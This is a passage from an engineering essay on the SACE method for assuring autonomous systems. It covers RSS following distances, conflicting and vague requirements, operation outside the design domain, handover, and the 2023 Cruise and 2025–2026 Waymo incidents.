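| Strategy | Car in roadworks | Office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the full autonomous capability in a narrower domain | Drives itself at a lower maximum speed | Makes deliveries by itself, but slowly and only in wide corridors |
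| Keep the domain and reduce the capability | Keeps its lane at up to normal speed while the driver does everything else | Goes everywhere, but a porter steers |
| Do both | Keeps its lane at a lower speed while the driver does everything else | Stays in wide corridors while a porter steers |

Reducing the capability moves work to a person, so the engineers have to show that the person is ready to do it. The driver in the roadworks may have been reading a minute earlier, and keeping the normal speed gives that driver the least time to understand the situation. The second strategy therefore looks like the worst choice for the car unless the handover happens well before the roadworks.

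An ROD can also bring back a hazard the engineers were trying to remove. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, an insulin pump that loses its connection to the hospital's patient records cannot change the infusion rate until the connection returns or a healthcare professional acts. But keeping the same rate while blood sugar rises is one of SACE's hazardous scenarios. The restriction may still be sensible if the pump alerts a nurse who can respond in time, but the SOC would need requirements for the alert and evidence about the nurse's response.

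### A following distance for cars

Hawkins and colleagues require the car to keep "sufficient distance", which is hard to test without a number. They refer to a calculation in Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The three worked at the driving technology company Mobileye and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

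RSS uses a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min) − v_f² / (2 a_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a_accel is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least a_min, and the front car at no more than a_max.

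Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour). The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before braking and 21²/8 = 55.125 metres while braking, and the front car covers 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres.

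Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that a rule like this is useful because it turns a question about the future into a condition that the car can check now. Whenever the gap is about to become too small, the car makes a "proper response", in this case braking, and a proof shows that it will not hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the RSS rule for one direction of travel do not collide.

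A proof of this kind shows that safety follows from the assumptions. The engineers still have to argue that the assumptions hold for their car on its roads. The distance is sensitive to them, as these variations on the example show:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Response takes 1.0 second | 56.5 m |
| Rear car can guarantee only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
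| Front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| Wet road halves both cars' braking | 70.5 m |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds | 73.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Assuming a very high braking rate would protect against more cases, but would leave gaps too large for normal traffic to flow. They propose that regulators choose reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. In a related calculation, *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) instead tests 27 combinations of reaction time and braking rates and reports no conclusion that depends on a single choice. A safety case could do the same and show which values would make the requirement inadequate.

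The engineers would also have to justify the following assumptions:

- The response time includes sensing, understanding and deciding, as well as the delay in the brakes.
- The car measures the gap and both speeds accurately. If it overestimates the gap by 5 metres, a true gap of 35.4 metres will look sufficient.
- The front car does not reverse.
- The rear car's guaranteed braking rate is lower than the front car's maximum. If a car with strong brakes follows a heavy lorry with weak ones, the gap may be smallest while both are still moving, and the formula may understate the distance.

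RSS also has a different aim from SACE. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a self-driving car never to *cause* an accident, because no car can prevent every accident other drivers might cause. Hasuo puts this more directly, saying that a vehicle that respects the rules is not responsible for an accident. A SACE safety case concerns the risk of harm, whoever is to blame. If reckless drivers often cut in front of the car, its manufacturer has to consider that hazard even though the car would not be at fault.

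### The Stage 3 argument

The engineers end the stage by arguing that the SOC is good enough. Slightly reworded, SACE's pattern is:

- G3.1: The SOC sufficiently mitigates all the identified hazardous scenarios.
  - G3.2: If the system meets the SOC, the risk of {hazardous scenario} is sufficiently mitigated.
    - G3.3: The system-level safety requirements sufficiently mitigate {hazardous scenario}.
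      - Evidence: the SOC justification report.
    - G3.4 (optional): The ODM includes the constraints needed to mitigate {hazardous scenario}.
      - G3.5: The engineers have defined appropriate RODs for the specified conditions.
        - Evidence: the SOC justification report.
      - G3.6: The engineers have defined the necessary reductions in capability for the specified conditions.
        - Evidence: the SOC justification report.

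If G3.4 applies, the engineers must support at least one of G3.5 and G3.6.

All the evidence comes from one report, so its quality matters a great deal. Hawkins and colleagues want the report to justify the mitigation of each scenario individually, and they ask stakeholders such as developers and operators for an independent view. For the robot's collision scenario, the report should contain the stopping-distance calculation, measurements of the brakes on each type of floor, and reasons for the chosen margin. A bare statement that "the robot stops for obstacles" would fill the same place in the diagram without justifying the mitigation.

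Hawkins and colleagues also suggest simulation, possibly by feeding recorded sensor data to the real hardware. Replaying recordings is a good way to check whether the robot recognises a person, but it is less useful for checking a decision that changes what the robot would see next. For example, if the robot stops 2 metres earlier than the machine that made the recording, the data will still show it moving down the corridor.

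### Requirements that conflict

The pattern considers hazardous scenarios one at a time, but the robot has to meet all its requirements at once. Suppose the SOC contains these two:

- When a person is in the robot's path, the robot shall stop before reaching them.
- The robot shall not stop in front of a fire exit.

Each of the two requirements mitigates its own hazard, but the robot cannot meet both if someone steps out in front of it as it passes a fire exit.

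The G3.2 claims in SACE's argument would not reveal this conflict between requirements. G3.2 is the claim that the risk is sufficiently mitigated *if* the system meets the SOC. When two requirements conflict, no system can always meet the SOC, but every G3.2 claim could still look sound because none of them covers what happens in the conflict. The problem should emerge when the engineers try to show that the robot satisfies the SOC (G4), but by then they may have built it.

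A simple remedy would be to add a claim that the requirements are consistent, supported by evidence that the robot has at least one acceptable action in every operating scenario. For the fire exit, the engineers could borrow the rule for box junctions and let the robot enter the area in front of the exit only when it can see a clear way across. They would still need to decide which requirement takes priority in the rare case when someone steps in front of the robot as it crosses. Stopping for the person and then moving clear within a few seconds seems better than driving on.

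Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to avoid such conflicts. They noted that if a car had to accelerate slightly whenever another approached quickly from behind, it might have to brake for the car in front at the same time. Their rule for following other cars only ever limits a car's acceleration, so the car can calculate a limit for each other car and obey the strictest. Engineers cannot always arrange requirements this way. For example, an insulin pump can do harm by giving either too much or too little insulin.

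### Requirements that are too vague

Hawkins and colleagues give an example requirement that an insulin pump's alarms and warnings in a busy intensive care unit must not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" nurses from their other tasks. The concern is reasonable, because a nurse silencing one pump may miss something more serious at the next bed. But the requirement does not meet SACE's condition that SOC requirements be clear and unambiguous.

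If the patient turned out to be well, one reviewer might consider an alarm unnecessary, while another might think it was necessary because the pump could not have known that. A pump with no alarm would meet the requirement because it would never distract anyone. The requirement also applies to the pump's "alarms and warnings function", although Hawkins and colleagues advise against writing SOC requirements for parts of a system.

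EARS cannot fix this, because the sentence already fits the template for a requirement that always applies. Hawkins and colleagues recommend project dictionaries or more formal definitions to settle what words mean. Here the engineers could define an unnecessary alarm as one that sounds when the patient's blood sugar is within agreed limits and the pump is working normally. They could then set a maximum rate, but they would have to consider the whole ward, because two unnecessary alarms per pump in a 12-hour shift would mean one every half hour for a unit with 12 patients.

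They would also need a second requirement, such as that the pump shall alert a nurse within one minute when blood sugar leaves the agreed limits. The two requirements conflict, because a more sensitive alarm will usually give more false alerts. If both include numbers, clinicians can at least discuss whether the balance is right. The numbers can still be wrong, and a precise limit not tested on a ward may be no safer than a vague one.

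### The Cruise collision

McDermid and colleagues say that the SOC of a self-driving car should require it to give way to emergency services. They cite a collision in San Francisco in August 2023 as evidence that self-driving cars do not always do so.

Late on 17 August, a driverless Cruise taxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine. The engine had its lights and siren on, according to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023). The taxi's passenger went to hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe.

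Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023) stated that the car identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view, and the siren as soon as it was distinguishable from background noise. Buildings hid the engine until it was very close to the junction. The engine had also moved into the oncoming lane to get past the red light, which made its path harder to predict. The car recognised the risk and braked, but could not avoid the collision. CBS News reported that a firefighter at the scene said the car did not yield. In ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023), a firefighter said that the car seemed to have "lurched". ABC7 News also noted that the fire department is responsible for checking that a junction is clear.

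Suppose the SOC had contained this requirement: *When the car detects an emergency vehicle, it shall brake and give way.* On Cruise's account, the car detected the engine and braked, so it did much of what the requirement describes and still crashed. The requirement does not state how early the car must detect the engine or where it must stop.

California law is more detailed. *Section 21806* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires drivers to yield on the "immediate approach" of an emergency vehicle with a siren and a red light. They must pull over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stay there until it has passed. But the section does not define "immediate approach" as a distance or a time. Engineers need a threshold in advance, even though a court can decide afterwards whether a driver reacted soon enough.

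An imaginary junction shows why the threshold matters, though its figures are not estimates for the Cruise collision. Suppose buildings hide a fire engine until it is 2 seconds from crossing the car's path. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second, with its front 10 metres from the engine's path. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it would end up more than 3 metres into the engine's path. If it kept going, it might just clear a path 3 metres wide, with a quarter of a second to spare. Neither choice is acceptable. At 5 metres per second, it would need only 4.6 metres and could stop well short of the path.

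As with the robot at a doorway, a better requirement would apply before the other vehicle is visible. RSS includes two informal rules that point the same way: to be careful where visibility is limited, and to treat right of way as something that others give. For example:

*While the car is approaching a junction with a restricted view, when a siren is audible and the car cannot establish that its source is clear of the junction, the car shall slow enough to stop before entering, even on a green light.*

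"Audible" would need a definition in terms of siren volume and background noise, since Cruise's car identified the siren only when it stood out from the noise. The requirement would probably apply often, since Cruise reported more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, or roughly 800 a day across its fleet. Cars that slowed or stopped for every distant siren could cause rear-end collisions or block the road that the fire engine needed, so the engineers would have to analyse those scenarios too.

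The public accounts do not show which part of a SACE argument would have failed. If nobody had considered a fire engine in the oncoming lane, the list of hazardous scenarios was incomplete. If the car did everything required of it, the requirements were too weak. If it should have stopped and did not, the fault was in the car's performance. The next day, ABC7 News filmed another Cruise car stopping at the same junction only after a fire engine had passed. This suggests a wider problem than one awkward corner, although two encounters are little evidence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet during the investigation, to 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

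The problem continued after Cruise. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). California had approved new regulations in April (California DMV, 2026, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). One rule requires manufacturers to direct their fleets to leave and avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency message, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

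In SACE's terms, such a message creates a temporary ROD that excludes the emergency zone. The rule has a clear trigger, a required response and a time limit, so an assessor can test it. It would not prevent a collision with a fire engine on its way to the emergency, when a car may have only two seconds to react. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which could help engineers find where their requirements or cars fall short in those encounters.

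## Operation outside the intended context

Engineers write the safe operating concept for conditions inside the operational domain model (ODM), because those are the conditions they have evidence for. The seventh stage of SACE deals with what the system does outside the ODM. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to argue that the system will never leave its ODM. The office robot's engineers can lock the door to the car park, for example, but they can't stop a pipe from bursting. Planning for a person to take over may also be impracticable or unethical, since the only passenger in a driverless taxi might be unable to drive.

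SACE lists six ways a system can end up outside its ODM while still operating autonomously, and gives examples for an office robot.

| How it happens | Example for the office robot |
|---|---|
| The surroundings change suddenly | A burst pipe floods the corridor |
| The system does not recognise the boundary | The robot rolls into the car park, which its software treats as another corridor |
| The boundary is ambiguous, badly defined or has moved | The ODM allows "damp" floors but not "wet" ones |
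| The system recognises the boundary too late | The robot detects the water after driving through three metres of it |
| Nobody and nothing can take over, so carrying on is the safest option | The robot calls a technician from in front of a fire exit, and nobody answers |
| The system takes too long to stop operating autonomously | The technician answers, but the remote controls take a minute to connect |

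Better sensors would help with late or missed recognition, but not with an ambiguous boundary. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow. If the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear point at which to stop. Its engineers could remove the ambiguity with a measurable rule, such as stopping in any rain or snow below 3°C, although the robot would then lose some working hours in cold rain.

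### The Stage 7 argument

At the end of the stage, engineers complete an argument with three branches. Its main claims, slightly reworded, are:

- G7: The system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context.
  - G7.1: The system recognises when it is leaving the ODM.
    - G7.4: The way it interprets the boundary is appropriate.
    - G7.5: The engineers have sufficiently mitigated all potentially hazardous recognition failures.
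  - G7.2: The system follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside the ODM.
    - G7.8: The engineers have identified the hazardous scenarios that could arise there.
    - G7.9: They have defined a strategy that minimises the risk from those scenarios.
    - G7.10: The system implements the strategy.
  - G7.3: The system remains safe during all transitions across the boundary.
    - G7.11: The engineers have sufficiently identified the unsafe transitions.
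    - G7.12: They have minimised the risk from those transitions.

G7 refers to the whole operating context, which includes the operating scenarios, but the three branches refer only to the ODM, so they miss unanticipated scenarios within it. Suppose the ODM includes children, but nobody thought of a child sitting on the floor. When the robot meets one, it is still inside its ODM, so it has no reason to start the strategy for operating outside it. The argument for safe operation inside the context doesn't cover this case either.

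G7.9 is also weaker than the claim it supports, because the strategy with the least risk may still be dangerous if every option is bad. Suppose a drone leaves its ODM on one flight in 1,000, and its best strategy ends in a crash one time in ten. Excursions would then cause one crash in every 10,000 flights. Engineers could halve that rate by improving the strategy or by halving the number of excursions. Hawkins and colleagues expect time outside the ODM to be limited, but their pattern includes no claim about how often excursions happen.

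### Recognising the boundary

A system relies on its sensors to compare its surroundings with the ODM, so it can only approximate the boundary. Sometimes it can't measure the relevant condition and needs a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODM sets a maximum rainfall but which has no proper rain gauge. The car uses its automatic wipers' sensor instead, and treats the threshold for rapid wiping as the boundary. This is acceptable because rapid wiping starts at a lower rainfall than the ODM's maximum. The engineers would need to check that this stays true as the sensor ages, since its readings can drift.

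An ODM can also have gaps, or limits that combine several conditions. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that looks for tumours in scans of patients aged 40 to 45 or 65 to 85, because its developers had training data only for those ages. A 55-year-old falls between the two ranges and is therefore outside the ODM. Another example is a vehicle that may drive in fog only by day, with at least 10 metres of visibility and at less than 60 miles per hour. This would be an alarming safety limit, because a car at 60 miles per hour covers 10 metres in less than 0.4 seconds. The permitted speed would have to fall with the visibility, and the car would have to monitor both together.

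Engineers consider at least four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the ODM. In each case they look for faults of timing, accuracy and hysteresis, which here means how long the system holds on to one conclusion after the readings change. For a drone with a wind limit, the faults might include these:

| Case | Timing | Accuracy | Hysteresis |
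|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | The warning comes too late to land | A sheltered sensor misses the rising wind | One calm second cancels the warning |
| Crossing | The drone registers the crossing several seconds late | A false reading causes a needless landing on a road | The status changes with every gust |
| Approaching from outside | The drone prepares to resume its flight too early | The shelter of a building looks like a falling wind | The drone keeps preparing after the wind rises again |
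| Re-entering | The drone resumes so late that its battery runs low | It takes off in wind that is still above the limit | It stays grounded for hours after the wind drops |

A system is likely to switch rapidly in and out of its domain when the boundary is a single number and conditions stay close to it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that counts as outside its domain when communication latency exceeds 250 milliseconds. If latency varies between 240 and 260 milliseconds, the vehicle could cross the boundary many times a minute. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside for a minimum period, and biasing the switch towards recognising early that the system has left its domain. The drone might land when its sensor reads 9 km/h, for example, but take off again only after five minutes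 below 7 km/h.

### How much margin a drone needs

Engineers can allow for errors and delays by making the system respond before it reaches the real limit. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in wind below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses 12 km/h as its boundary. They don't calculate whether the 3 km/h margin is enough, which depends on how fast the wind rises, how well the drone measures it and what the drone has to do next.

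Suppose the wind rises by 0.5 km/h every second. The sensor reads 1 km/h too low, and its readings are 4 seconds old. When it reads 12 km/h, the wind was 13 km/h 4 seconds ago and has since risen by 2 km/h, so it is already 15 km/h when the drone responds. If landing takes 6 seconds, the wind will reach 18 km/h by the time the drone is on the ground.

To land within the limit, the drone needs to respond at a reading of

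15 − 1 − 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 9 km/h.

At that reading, the true wind speed is 12 km/h, and it reaches 15 km/h as the drone lands. The lower trigger reduces flying time, because the drone will now land on many days when the wind would have levelled off at 11 km/h. A sensor with a lag of 1 second would allow a trigger of 10.5 km/h. If the wind could rise by 1 km/h every second, the original sensor would need a trigger of 4 km/h, and the drone would hardly ever fly. The engineers would do better to use a weather forecast or find a quicker way to land.

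The simplified boundary also drops the separate limit for gusts. If the 12 km/h figure refers to average wind, the drone could keep flying in an average wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h, which would satisfy the simplified rule but break the ODM's gust limit. A justification for G7.4 therefore has to show that the simplified boundary lies entirely inside the real one. Tests can only sample a boundary that depends on several interacting conditions, so SACE recommends adding simulation and analysis.

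### Monitoring in operation

Machine learning creates a second boundary, because a learned component may perform badly on inputs unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the real world, the operational design domain (ODD, the automotive name for the ODM) and the model of that domain that developers create when they use AI. This model is approximate and does not cover the whole domain. For example, if an ODM includes rain but the training images show rain only in daylight, a car driving on a rainy night is within its ODM but in conditions missing from the training data. A rainfall sensor would not detect this mismatch.

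Out-of-distribution detection aims to recognise unfamiliar inputs of this kind. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), some researchers monitor conditions such as the vehicle's state and its environment, while others monitor the range and distribution of a component's data. The boundaries these monitors check do not always match, so engineers may need both. They would also need a rule for when the two disagree. Responding to an alarm from either monitor catches more exits from the intended context but also causes more needless stops.

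A learned monitor can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural detectors because they would need their own training, assurance and ODD. This is a good argument for using simple measurements where they exist, such as a thermometer for the farm robot. It is less help for a car that has to recognise an unusual road layout from camera images, because no simple instrument measures that.

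*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) develops a safety argument similar to SACE's for driverless trucks that travel between depots. One claim is that the truck correctly classifies conditions such as snowfall. Another is that it compares them with the permitted conditions and recognises when they fall outside those limits. A possible third claim links this to the manoeuvre that follows. The paper also suggests measuring how often the truck misses heavy snow in service. If heavy snow falls on one trip in 100 and the detector misses it 5% of the time, one trip in 2,000 would be in undetected heavy snow. The operator would need separate weather records to find the misses, since the truck's log includes only the snow it detected.

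Such continuing measurement would strengthen G7.1, which SACE supports only with evidence from before deployment. Undetected exits matter because the vehicle may have lost its ability to reach safety as well as its normal performance. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* describes a vehicle that can still drive outside its domain but could no longer carry out an emergency manoeuvre. If a fault then occurs, the vehicle may stop safely only by chance.

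### Crossing the boundary

SACE's analysis of transitions uses a model with four states:

| | Inside the ODM | Outside the ODM |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating autonomously** | State 1 | State 2 |
| **Not operating autonomously** | State 3 | State 4 |

Birch, Blackburn and colleagues developed the model for MISRA, a consortium that publishes guidance for the car industry, and presented it in *A Structured Argument for Assuring Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF)* (2020). According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the model is meant to help engineers reason about completeness. Birch and colleagues apply it to a feature that drives a car in motorway traffic jams. If visibility suddenly drops, the car goes from state 1 to state 2, and then to state 4 when the driver takes over.

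Hawkins and colleagues draw eight arrows between the states, but their table of transitions has 12 rows. The four extra rows describe diagonal moves, in which the system crosses the boundary and switches autonomy on or off at the same instant. Birch and colleagues leave these out of their diagram because the two changes are very unlikely to coincide exactly, although the time between them could be very short.

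This is more than a drafting inconsistency, because each diagonal move can happen by two routes that may differ in safety.

| Move | Assessment in SACE's table | Routes through the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Should be safe if the handover succeeds in time | A person takes over before the boundary (1–3–4) or after it (1–2–4) |
| 2 to 3 | Should be safe | The system returns, then a person takes over (2–1–3), or a person takes over and drives it back (2–4–3) |
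| 3 to 2 | Should never happen | Autonomy starts just before the system leaves (3–1–2) or just after (3–4–2) |
| 4 to 1 | Normal; should be safe | Autonomy starts after the system enters (4–3–1) or before (4–2–1) |

The last row of SACE's table, "4 to 1", is the most misleading because it labels two different routes as normal. If a driver enters the motorway and then switches on the traffic jam feature, there is no problem. If the feature starts on the slip road, it operates outside its ODM for a few seconds, which should never happen according to the table. Engineers could fix this by deleting the diagonal rows and analysing each two-step route, including the time the system spends in the middle state.

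The table also understates the risk of moving from state 2 to state 4. According to the table, ending autonomous operation outside the ODM should be safe because it removes a high risk. But if nobody is ready to take over, switching off a car's autonomy in fog leaves it with no driver. Birch and colleagues warn about this. The table attaches a condition about successful handover to the moves out of state 1, and the move from state 2 to state 4 needs it even more.

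Crossing the boundary repeatedly adds to the risk. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that navigates by itself only where the channel is wide enough. Where the width varies, the ship might hand control to the crew and take it back many times. It could keep control for too long as the channel narrows, or give it up in open water when no one is at the controls. One remedy is a longer route with wider channels. It would also help to adopt the claim, proposed by Birch and colleagues, that common and predictable conditions will not regularly force the system to hand back control.

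### Handing over to a person

Handover is often an appropriate response to leaving the ODM, but it takes time. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. A driver can touch the wheel much sooner, but also has to understand the traffic and regain proper control. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.1 kilometres in 35 seconds. A handover request two kilometres before a known motorway exit therefore leaves enough time, but a fog bank 200 metres ahead gives the driver only about six seconds.

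SACE cites driving studies from 2013 and 2014, and its July 2026 revision cites no newer ones on this point. Engineers should not apply the 35-second figure to every system. They need measurements from their own system, taken with people who have been doing what its users will be doing, such as reading or sleeping.

Handovers can also become harder as they become less frequent. If engineers improve a system so that it asks for help once a year instead of once a week, its users will get less practice, and the remaining requests will probably come in the hardest situations. Commercial pilots maintain their skills through formal training and certification, but Hawkins and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many users of autonomous systems. An employer could train the technician who rescues office robots, while a car manufacturer has much less influence over its customers.

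A person may also take over when the system is doing the right thing. Suppose an insulin pump pauses while blood sugar is still high, because it has already given insulin that has not yet taken effect. A nurse who sees only the high reading might override the pump and give a dangerous extra dose. A display that explains the pause would help, though it can be difficult to show why a complex system made a decision. Finally, the engineers have to make clear who has authority at each moment, because a ship is left with nobody steering if its crew believe the autopilot still has control after it has handed over.

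### Minimum risk strategies

If handover is too slow or there is nobody to take over, the system has to reduce the risk by itself. The simplest strategy is to return to the ODM. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep and should rise again. A car can't change extreme weather, so it needs another strategy. A satellite that loses contact with the ground may enter a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands.

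The satellite can wait in this state because usually nothing is nearby for it to hit. A drone blown out to sea can't simply follow its normal rule of landing, and a car has to protect both its passengers and the people around it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask engineers to use established methods such as HAZOP and STPA to analyse likely conditions outside the ODM before choosing a strategy.

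The choice also depends on which risks people will accept. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car's engineers judge whether a risk is acceptable, while its passengers and other road users bear it. They ask engineers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. Documentation alone doesn't give pedestrians any influence over the decision, and a strategy that clears the road quickly may benefit drivers while increasing the risk to pedestrians.

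For road vehicles, engineers often describe a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects to the name because the condition is a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily the option with the lowest risk. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites 2024 research that found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the choice of stopping strategy affect safety after a fault.

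### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal in San Francisco stopped in a traffic lane. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. Koopman reconstructed the events that followed, using reports that Cruise had commissioned. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

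| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the taxi slows |
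| 8.8 s | The taxi finally stops |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that its cars chose between pulling over and staying still based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classified this collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent also found that the taxi had failed to detect the woman's location and got its own wrong.

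The taxi was on an ordinary city street, below the speed limit, so a monitor for weather, roads and speed would probably have found nothing wrong. Although this makes the crash a poor test of boundary recognition, it is useful for testing a strategy to "stop safely". That strategy requires the taxi both to stop and to be somewhere safe, and here the two requirements conflicted. The taxi had already stopped, but it caused further harm when it tried to reach a better place.

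The strategy also relied on the taxi's perception when it was least reliable. The vehicle's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should establish the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. A brief wait for remote staff would also have been justified. They connected within five seconds and, according to the reports, could see and hear that the taxi had hit someone, but it was already moving by then.

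Cruise updated its software so that a car would stay still in the same circumstances, and recalled 950 units. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could otherwise recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day, that would be once every 100 to 1,000 days. Staying still is a sensible default after hitting a person, but engineers would still have to plan for exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing.

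### Stopped cars in San Francisco

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's decision to make its cars pull over so quickly. Waymo's driverless taxis had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of the taxis standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

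The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks.

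Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they receive ten a minute and reply almost immediately. If a power cut raises that to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request will take 15 minutes to answer. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem.

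The Waymo service could not handle the city as a whole, even though a single car may have been able to handle each junction. Engineers could make prompt remote help an explicit condition of the ODM. A car would then be outside its ODM when a reply took longer than, say, 20 seconds, and the operator could start to withdraw cars before they blocked the streets. MISRA warns about such hidden dependencies. Organisations that provide vehicles, roads and supporting services make assumptions about one another, and nobody is responsible for checking that all the assumptions are true.

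Stopped cars can also obstruct each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. Coordinating this is hard if engineers treat each car and its remote support as a separate case, and SACE, which covers one system at a time, would not require them to consider it. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park so it could bring the cars back in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. Three days after the power cut, the company announced an update to give its cars more context about regional power cuts.

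That update would not address every reason for getting stuck. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday. A vehicle whose strategy ends with waiting therefore needs enough energy to wait and then drive away. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused its service in the city. SACE uses flash flooding as its example of a change that a vehicle can't anticipate. The vehicle's operator may have more warning from a storm forecast, and could withdraw cars from low-lying streets before the water rises.

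### Conditions nobody analysed

Analysing conditions outside the ODM may seem pointless, because engineers could have included in the ODM any condition they understand well enough to analyse, and the analysis will miss any that nobody has thought of.

The first part of this objection is wrong because the two kinds of analysis support different claims. To include snow in the farm robot's ODM, engineers must show that the robot can do its whole job safely in snow. To treat snow as a condition outside the ODM, they need only show that the robot will recognise it, stop its tools and wait safely for collection. They may have good evidence for this second claim without having any for the first.

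The second part is harder to answer. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers can analyse only what they can imagine, so they don't expect an exhaustive analysis. They allow generalisations and approximations, and add that conditions outside the ODM are often not very different from those inside. This is a reasonable account of what engineers can do, but it doesn't justify G7.8 as written, which implies that engineers have identified all the relevant hazardous scenarios. It also offers little reassurance about the rare conditions that are very different.

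It is better to design responses to symptoms that many unforeseen conditions share, such as slipping wheels, sensors that disagree or a vehicle that moves less than it should. The Cruise taxi provides some evidence for this approach. It never detected that a person was trapped underneath, but it still stopped because of the wheel slip. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. However, it began to slow about four seconds after it started dragging her, which was much too late.

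Engineers can test such responses without listing every possible cause. They could ask people who had no part in the design to invent conditions outside the ODM, then run the system in those conditions, in simulation or on a closed site, and record how often it reaches a safe state and how long it takes. For the office robot, someone might spill a bag of packing beads, tie a balloon to its sensor or put it in a moving lift. A poor result would show that the strategy depends too heavily on the conditions its designers anticipated.

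## Passing safety requirements down through the design

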